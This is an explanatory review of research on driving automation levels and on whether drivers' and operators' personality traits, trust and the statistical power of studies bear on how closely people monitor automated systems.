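Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a chosen distance behind the vehicle in front. The driver still steers, and must brake if the system fails to detect an obstacle or can't slow the car quickly enough. Partial automation also steers, keeping the car in its lane. Engineers call manual driving Level 0, adaptive cruise control Level 1 and partial automation Level 2. At Level 2 the driver may have little to do for long stretches but must keep watching the road and be ready to take over immediately. The driver may do something else only from Level 3 (conditional automation) upward, until the car signals them to take over.

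Drivers look away from the road for longer when the car automates more of the driving. Ebel and Lingenfelder (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, analysed 10,139 sequences of real-world driving. The average glance at the car's touchscreen lasted 12 per cent longer at Level 1 than in manual driving, and 20 per cent longer at Level 2.

These are averages, and Körber and Bengler had predicted in a 2014 review that individual drivers would differ. They noted that people varied considerably in experiments on other kinds of automation, for example in their ability to monitor. They sorted the possible causes of these differences into dispositions, stable traits, the person's current state, attitudes and demographic characteristics, and inferred which groups of drivers might be most at risk. These predictions were based on existing research, much of it about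 other machines, and still had to be tested in experiments with drivers.

### A test-track experiment on sensation-seeking

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) provided the main behavioural evidence on sensation-seeking. On a test track, 18 experienced drivers followed another vehicle in three conditions, in an order that varied between drivers. In one, they kept their own distance, averaging 2 seconds behind. In the other two, adaptive cruise control kept them 1.4 or 2.4 seconds behind. The drivers also searched for items in a secondary task and responded to hazards in a detection task.

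With cruise control, drivers found more items per minute but took longer to respond to hazards. Their position in the lane also varied more, although they steered in every condition. All these changes were greater in drivers who scored high on sensation-seeking.

Cruise control relieves drivers of keeping their distance, and they can reasonably spend that time on something else, so finding more items doesn't by itself show poor monitoring. But the drivers also steered less steadily and noticed hazards more slowly than before, so they probably gave the search more attention than cruise control had freed. Drowsiness could slow their responses too, but it wouldn't help them find more items.

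Whether high sensation-seekers gave the search too much attention depends partly on the gap to the vehicle ahead. A driver who responds 0.4 seconds later than usual has as much time to spare as in manual driving if the gap is long, but a second less if it is short. Comparing high sensation-seekers at the two gaps would show whether they searched less when the car was following closely.

Rudin-Brown and Parker also tested monitoring more directly by simulating a failure of the cruise control in the long-gap condition. Drivers with an external locus of control, who attribute events to outside forces rather than their own actions, were slower to intervene. The study's abstract does not mention a similar link with sensation-seeking. So although high sensation-seekers seem to have paid less attention to the road, it is less clear that they were worse at catching the failure.

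The sample was also very small. If the researchers divided it evenly into high and low scorers, each group had nine people. Two groups of nine must differ by about one standard deviation for the difference to be significant, which would be a very large effect for a personality trait. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because smaller differences don't reach significance. The experimenters had also asked the drivers to search, and high sensation-seekers may just have been keener to do well at it.

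Sensation-seekers may look away from the road more even without automation. *Sensation Seeking and Drivers’ Glance Behavior while Engaging in a Secondary Task* describes 70 people who tuned a radio while driving on a highway. Drivers who scored higher on sensation-seeking took longer glances away from the road if they were under 40, and looked away more often and for more time in total if they were over 40. But a general habit of looking away would not fully explain Rudin-Brown and Parker's result, because their high sensation-seekers changed more than other drivers when cruise control was on.

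One possible reason for this change is that cruise control takes away a driver's choice of speed. Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*, asked 35 people to drive a simulator by hand as if they were in a hurry. Sensation-seeking correlated .63 with a measure of their top speeds, and the link was weaker on roads with more obvious dangers. A driver who enjoys speed but has to follow another car at a fixed distance might look for stimulation elsewhere. If the link between sensation-seeking and distraction is also weaker when dangers are obvious, sensation-seekers would look away most when the automated car seems safest. Both ideas are guesses based on manual driving.

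### Where extraverted and conscientious drivers look

Eye tracking measures monitoring more directly than a search task does. Li, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, recorded the eye movements of 28 students during about 40 minutes in a Level 2 driving simulator. The students could do sums on a tablet while the car drove. An emergency, such as a crash ahead or pedestrians crossing the road, arose about every two minutes. The researchers warned the students that the car would fail to handle up to two of the 24 emergencies, and deducted money for each accident.

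While doing the sums, more conscientious students tended to spend a larger share of the time looking up at the road, mirrors and steering wheel (*r* = .34). They also looked up slightly more often (.21) and took control in more of the emergencies (.30). None of these correlations is significant, because in a group of 28 a correlation must reach about .37 to be so. Conscientiousness may still matter, since its true correlation with time spent looking up could plausibly be anywhere from about −.04 to .63.

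More extraverted students looked up slightly more often (*r* = .27) and for slightly longer in total (*r* = .21), though again not significantly. This is the opposite of what the need-for-stimulation explanation predicts. The three-second time limit on each sum may have kept these students alert, but the sums also gave them something more stimulating than the road to look at.

Taking control is a poorer measure of monitoring than looking up. The students took over in 9.6 emergencies on average, although the car would have crashed in at most two. Someone who often took over may have been anxious about losing money rather than better at judging when the car would fail.

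Openness was the only trait significantly related to where students looked. More open students looked up more often (*r* = .49) and for longer in total (*r* = .39). Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their laboratory task, where more open people were more complacent. Both results come from small groups, and they conflict, which is reason for caution about each.

A more recent experiment provides some evidence that introverts monitor automation more closely than extraverts. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) tested 30 young men in a desktop simulator, first with full automation, then with manual driving and finally at Level 2. During full automation, the men believed that the car would handle everything. At Level 2, they had to monitor the system and brake when it failed to deal with an obstacle. They spent 7 per cent of their looking time on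 the instruments during full automation and 32 per cent at Level 2. This share rose more in introverts than in extraverts (*r* = −.40).

Introverts may therefore respond more strongly when they have to monitor, but the evidence is fragile. The correlation was −.30 and not significant when calculated from ranks, which reduces the influence of unusual individuals. Tang and colleagues also reported 66 correlations, of which about three would be significant by chance.

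Information about the system also appeared in different places, on a tablet beside the instruments at Level 2 and on the windscreen with full automation. Part of the increase in looks at the instruments may therefore be due to the display's position. Drivers who look at the instruments more may also be looking at the road less.

Introverts did not clearly perform better either. Extraversion was not significantly related to how much the men improved at telling real hazards from harmless situations (*r* = −.29) or to the change in their braking time (*r* = −.07). Changes in looking, detection and braking time were almost unrelated to one another, so a trait that predicts one may not predict the others.

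Psychoticism, another trait measured by Eysenck's questionnaire, was more closely related to slow reactions. Men who scored higher on this scale, which includes a disregard for convention, tended to have a larger increase in reaction time from manual driving to Level 2 (*r* = .46). Such people might take the instruction to stay ready less seriously, but the scale's internal consistency was only .62, and Tang and colleagues had not set out to test this idea.

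### Responding to a request to take over

At Level 3 the car warns drivers when they need to take over, so they can respond quickly without having monitored it closely. In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 57 people took over from a simulated car nine times. They did a memory task until three beeps and a written message warned them of a collision scene seven seconds ahead.

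Liang and colleagues tried to predict takeover times from 13 driver characteristics, covering demographics, skill and driving style. After each takeover, they also asked the drivers how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The difference between the two ratings is the driver's perceived spare capacity. Once the researchers' model included perceived spare capacity, the 13 characteristics did not significantly improve its predictions.

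Drivers' characteristics may still have an effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that they influence how people perceive a takeover, so their effects overlap with those of spare capacity. If people who like risk feel more capable, for example, their ratings of spare capacity already include part of the effect of liking risk. Drivers who had just responded quickly may also have rated themselves as more capable, which would make spare capacity look like a better predictor than it is.

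The experiment is even weaker evidence about extraversion, conscientiousness and sensation-seeking. The researchers asked about attitudes to risk, which are only one part of sensation-seeking. And a driver who reacts quickly to a beep might not have noticed the danger without one.

### Changes over several weeks

Most experiments last less than an hour, but drivers can take weeks to get used to a car. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation. Later in the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes and hands off the task of driving when partial automation was on than when they drove manually.

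Growing familiarity with the car could cause some of this change. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* reports that drivers increasingly did secondary tasks over six to eight weeks with a Level 2 car, but the increase did not clearly depend on whether they were using the automation. They may have become more comfortable doing other things in that car, however it was being driven.

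Personality could matter more over long periods than in a single session. A sensation-seeker may find an automated car exciting on the first day and dull a month later, while a conscientious driver may keep checking routinely after others have stopped. To test this, researchers would need to give personality questionnaires to drivers in long trials and compare their automated and manual driving. Without the manual comparison, they could mistake a general increase in multitasking for growing complacency about the automation.

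### Surveys and the choice to use automation

Surveys can reach far more drivers than experiments, but many of them ask about attitudes. *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers’ Automation Use* (Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg, 2023) summarises an early example, a 2015 survey by Kyriakidis and colleagues. The survey linked higher extraversion with manual driving and higher neuroticism with enjoying manual driving less. More agreeable people were more willing to let a car send information to other road users and to organisations such as insurers. An extravert who prefers to steer may switch automation on less often, but could still watch it closely when it is on.

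Halama and colleagues observed how often 38 drivers used a Tesla's automation on a 24-kilometre route in the north of Berlin. The drivers could switch it on whenever it was available. Neither conscientiousness (*r* = −.17) nor extraversion (*r* = −.06) significantly predicted how often they used it, but more neurotic drivers used it less (*r* = −.40).

The drivers used some form of automation in 91 per cent of the recorded stretches, which left little variation for personality to explain. Two experimenters were also in the car, which probably made everyone more careful. The study measured only the drivers' use of automation, not how closely they monitored it.

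Another weakness was that the questionnaire had just two questions for each trait. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 628 regular users of Level 2 cars with the same questionnaire. The two conscientiousness questions did not form a reliable scale, so the researchers left the trait out of their analysis. Halama and colleagues may therefore have missed an effect of conscientiousness because they measured it badly.

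Surveys can, however, reveal habits that drivers might hide from an experimenter in the passenger seat. Of Nordhoff's respondents, 68 per cent said they switched automation off when driving was fun, but only 26 per cent did so when they became bored and 22 per cent when they became sleepy. Most of these drivers did not report using automation less when bored, although Brady and colleagues had suggested that operators might do so to stay engaged.

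Extraversion did not predict how safe Nordhoff's respondents felt or how much they trusted the car. Those who trusted it more were more inclined to do other things while it drove. Extraversion is therefore unlikely to increase distraction by raising trust, though it could do so through boredom, for example. The respondents came largely from owners' clubs and online forums, and enthusiasts may play down their own unsafe habits.

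*Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles* analyses the largest of these surveys, which asked 9,339 people in nine countries about their intention to use Level 3 automation, in a car that drivers would not have to watch. The results supported most of the researchers' hypotheses about how the Big Five traits relate to the beliefs behind that intention. However, a correlation of about .02 is significant in a sample this large, so a significant effect may have no practical importance. People might also want such a car for different reasons, for example because they find monitoring tiresome or want to read on a long commute.

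## Pooled results, trust and statistical power

Most experiments on personality and automation are too small to be conclusive on their own. Pooling their results in a meta-analysis should give a better estimate. Brady and colleagues did this for the US Air Force because the existing experiments were small and their results conflicted.

### The Air Force meta-analysis

Brady and colleagues included studies that measured at least one of the traits or abilities they were interested in and at least one relevant outcome. Their estimates of performance with automation used only those studies in which participants interacted with an automated system or got help from one, which excluded experiments where people just steered a drone by remote control. Many researchers had measured personality without reporting how it correlated with performance, so Brady and colleagues calculated the correlation from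 other statistics or asked the researchers for it. They then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight.

The average correlation between conscientiousness and performance with automation was .26. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of average correlations reasonably compatible with the data, ran from .08 to .42. The estimate for extraversion was close to zero, but its interval ran from −.44 to .36. That range includes both a large advantage for introverts and a fairly large one for extraverts, so the result doesn't show that extraversion is unimportant.

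Brady and colleagues also pooled results from monitoring tasks, including ordinary vigilance tests. Performance on these tasks correlated .19 with conscientiousness and −.15 with extraversion, both statistically significant. The extraversion result agrees with the slight advantage for introverts in earlier research on vigilance.

Neither overall performance nor a vigilance score measures exactly how closely people monitor an automated aid. Brady and colleagues could not produce an estimate for complacency itself because too few studies measured the same outcomes.

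They suspect that there are moderators, conditions that change the size or direction of an effect, partly because the intervals are wide. Their method allows the true correlation to differ between studies, so an interval widens when studies disagree, but it also widens when there are few participants. A single study of 24 people would give an interval about as wide as the one for extraversion.

Differences between types of task are better evidence of moderators. Conscientiousness correlated −.07 with performance on multitasking tests, and the correlation was negative in every study that Brady and colleagues pooled. The researchers suggest that conscientious people may insist on doing things themselves and attending to every detail. This would help them on a vigilance test but could harm them when they are very busy and the aid is accurate. Extraversion also had opposite relationships with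 monitoring and multitasking.

As an example, Brady and colleagues cite Lin's drone experiment, in which they say conscientious people relied less on the automation under high workload, were less accurate and missed more tasks. But Lin's summary was that conscientious people performed better when demand was high, so it is doubtful that the example supports their point. The correlation of −.07 is also tiny, accounting for about 0.5 per cent of the variance. Brady and colleagues had too few studies of automation to test for moderators directly.

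The meta-analysis did not cover sensation-seeking. The closest trait it included was proneness to boredom, which correlated at .31 with performance with automation. Brady and colleagues call this correlation positive, which would mean that easily bored people performed better. But they explain it by the difficulty of staying attentive during long periods of monitoring, which would make easily bored people perform worse. Because the direction is unclear, the figure can't be used as evidence about sensation-seeking.

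No later meta-analysis appears to have pooled results on how any of the three traits relates to monitoring automation. More recent reviews mostly concern trust.

### Trust as a possible link

Personality could affect monitoring indirectly if some kinds of people trust machines more and people who trust a machine check it less. Brady and colleagues pooled studies that measured trust by questionnaire and found moderate correlations with trust for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and a low one for extraversion. If trust reduces checking, conscientious people's higher trust should make them check less, which would work against any tendency to check more because they are careful.

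*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that personal characteristics are among the significant predictors of trust in AI. That category is too broad to show how any one trait relates to trust. It is uncertain even whether extraverts trust automation more or less than other people do. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes two studies of automated driving with conflicting results. In the simulator experiment by Li and colleagues, more extraverted people reported less trust in automated driving. In a study by Kraus and colleagues, extraverts trusted other people more, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more.

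The evidence that trusting people monitor less is weaker than it first appears. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged four correlations between trust and monitoring and got −.14. Leaving out one of them changed the average to −.31, but that figure is an unweighted mean of three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from only six.

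The correlation that Patton left out was .35, from a study of 45 people who could click to see more information before accepting the automation's suggestion. People who trusted the automation more looked at this information more often. Patton argues that clicking and interpreting new information takes more effort than glancing at a display. But clicking to see the data is also one of the clearest signs that someone is checking the automation. When this study is included and each result is weighted by its number of participants, the average correlation is close to zero.

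*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three of the team's own experiments. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the automated task less often. Trust in how the automation worked, or in the purpose behind it, showed no such relationship. A general trust questionnaire may therefore miss the kind of trust that is related to monitoring.

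Even if trust does reduce monitoring, personality can have only a small effect by this route. Suppose that a trait correlates .15 with trust, and that trust correlates −.30 with monitoring. The route through trust then contributes about

.15 × −.30 = −.045

to the correlation between the trait and monitoring. On its own, a correlation of −.045 would account for about 0.2 per cent of the variance. The calculation also assumes that trust affects checking and not the other way round. In practice, people who check an aid often and find few errors may come to trust it more.

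Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, measured both trust and checking. They had 130 people keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector indicated whether a set of four drone photographs contained a threat. To check the photographs, people had to switch away from the steering display. The detector was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time. People rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

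Chung and Yang sorted people into three groups by these ratings. In the largest, with 91 people, trust rose and fell steadily with the detector's record. Another 25 people, whom the researchers called disbelievers, hardly trusted the detector, and the trust of the remaining 14 swung widely. Disbelievers checked the photographs on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent in the largest group and 54 per cent among those whose trust swung. Their extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection scores, and they steered worse than the largest group.

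Conscientiousness did not differ significantly between the groups. Extraversion did, but only just (*p* = .05). Disbelievers were the most introverted, averaging 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.0 in the largest group and 3.5 among people whose trust swung. Introverts might therefore check more because they are less trusting, not because they are more alert. But in direct comparisons, disbelievers differed significantly in extraversion only from the 14 people whose trust swung, who checked almost as little as the largest group. And Chung and Yang grouped people by their pattern of trust, not by how much they checked.

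They then used extraversion and six other characteristics to predict which group each person belonged to, with 70 per cent accuracy. Putting everyone in the largest group would have been just as accurate, since it contained 91 of the 130 people. Unlike that method, though, the model was fairly good at identifying people in the two smaller groups.

In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) found even less sign of a link. Seventy students played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car, took over driving when prompted, and rated their trust every 25 seconds. The researchers sorted them into 31 believers, 23 oscillators and 16 disbelievers. The groups did not differ significantly in extraversion or conscientiousness.

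The researchers used the personality answers, among many other measures, to form the groups, which should have made differences in personality easier to find. But the groups were so small that believers and disbelievers would have had to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. The paper reports a difference in agreeableness with a *p* of .033, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to a *p* of about .09.

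Trust is also a poor guide to whether people use or follow automation. Patton found an average correlation of only .15 between trust and such behaviour, with individual results ranging from −.23 to .71. In a later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens describe the correlation as low and found that making automation more reliable raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their dependence on it. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* cites a study in which the Big Five predicted people's beliefs about trust and their intentions, but not their trusting behaviour. Another study it cites did find a link with behaviour, in a game between people.

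Traits might influence behaviour without changing trust. Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang tested 52 people doing two tasks at once and found that dependence on automation was associated with agreeableness, decision-making style and willingness to take risks. Risk-taking is part of sensation-seeking, so this is a reason to study sensation-seeking directly, though dependence does not measure how closely people check the automation.

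### What the samples can detect

When an experiment finds no significant relationship, the true correlation may still be large enough to matter. To work out how large it could be, researchers use a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which converts a correlation into a value whose sampling error depends only on the number of people, *n*:

z = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3).

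The 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of z, and the researcher converts its ends back into correlations. With 24 people, as in Singh's experiment, the standard error is 1/√21, or .22, so an observed correlation of 0 would have an interval from about −.40 to .40. Drzakowski found a correlation of −.03 between extraversion and disagreement with the luggage detector among 124 students. The interval for that correlation runs from about −.21 to .15. Her result rules out a large effect of extraversion on disagreement but is consistent with a correlation of −.15, which Brady and colleagues found for monitoring tasks.

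Researchers can also calculate a study's statistical power, its chance of finding a significant result if the true correlation has a given size. The usual target is 80 per cent, which requires about

*n* = (2.8 / z)² + 3

people, where z is the converted value of the true correlation. A correlation of .20 needs about 194 people and one of .10 needs about 780. Detecting the −.045 from the trust example would take about 3,900.

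The table gives the approximate power of four laboratory experiments with automated aids, for a simple correlation across the whole sample.

| Experiment | People | Power if true *r* = .10 | Power if true *r* = .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 24 | 7% | 15% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 | 10% | 27% |
| Drzakowski (detector scanned every bag) | 124 | 20% | 61% |
| Szalma and Taylor | 161 | 24% | 72% |

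None of the four reaches 80 per cent even for a correlation of .20.

### Why estimates may be too low or too high

Short personality questionnaires make real relationships look weaker than they are. Brady and colleagues found that studies of automation often used short questionnaires, sometimes with only ten items for all five traits, and that many authors did not report the questionnaires' reliability. In one study in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, for example, the internal consistency of a short scale was .72 for extraversion but only .59 for conscientiousness.

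Suppose that conscientiousness truly correlates .20 with monitoring and that the reliability of the monitoring score is .70. If the questionnaire's reliability is .85, the expected correlation is about .15, and an experiment needs about 330 people for 80 per cent power. If its reliability is only .59, the expected correlation falls to about .13, and the experiment needs about 470 people. A few more minutes of questions could therefore reduce the number of people needed by about 140. However, Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, rate a 20-item questionnaire as suitable for research on teams of people and AI but warn that a 120-item one may be cumbersome.

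Student samples can have a similar effect. Universities select people partly for qualities related to conscientiousness, so students may differ less in this trait than adults in general. If their scores were only 70 per cent as spread out as in the wider population, a correlation of .20 would shrink to about .14, and the experiment would need about twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting it. Comparing only strong introverts with strong extraverts makes the correlation larger instead.

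Chung and Yang's result for extraversion may be a false positive. They compared their three groups on 28 characteristics and found significant differences on seven, when chance alone would produce one or two. Chance is unlikely to explain all seven results, but it could easily explain one with a *p* of .05. None of the seven would pass a strict correction for 28 tests, which would require a *p* below .0018, because the smallest was .008.

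Selective publication makes effects look larger than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up significant results and journals are more likely to accept them. If the true correlation were .20, for example, every significant result in the expected direction from a sample of 24 would be about .40 or more, at least twice the true value. A meta-analysis based mainly on such results would exaggerate the effect. Brady and colleagues reduced this risk by obtaining unreported correlations, but they do not mention a test for missing studies in their account of the method.

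Unreliable questionnaires may have made the pooled correlation of .26 for conscientiousness too low, and selective publication may have made it too high. Nobody knows how large either error is, so they may not cancel out.

### The worth of a trait in choosing operators

Suppose an employer wants people who will catch an automated aid's failures. Applicants would catch 70 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the employer hires the fifth of applicants who score highest on a trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, those hired will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. Their expected advantage in monitoring is

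correlation × 1.4 × 15 percentage points.

Selecting applicants on a trait that correlates .10 with monitoring would raise the average detection rate from 70 to about 72 per cent, and selecting on one that correlates .20 would raise it to about 74 per cent. Because questionnaires are cheap, this gain could be worthwhile for an airline or air force that hires thousands of people. But the trait would be a poor guide to how well any one applicant monitors. If the employer hired the upper half of applicants on a trait that correlated .20 with monitoring, about 39 per cent of the poorest fifth of monitors would still be hired, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random.

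Ability tests would help more. In the pooled results, fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems, correlated .40 with performance on monitoring tasks. By the same calculation, hiring the top fifth of scorers on such a test would raise the detection rate to about 78 per cent. Conscientiousness had a pooled correlation of .19. If it were unrelated to fluid intelligence, adding a measure of it would raise the combined correlation only to about .44, and the people hired would catch about one more failure in every hundred.

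That gain also depends on the job. The pooled correlation between conscientiousness and multitasking was slightly negative, so hiring conscientious people to supervise several automated systems at once might bring no gain. Brady and colleagues recommend studying whether tests of monitoring and multitasking could help select operators, since these tests resemble the work. Little research has yet compared people's scores on such tests with how well they perform with automation.
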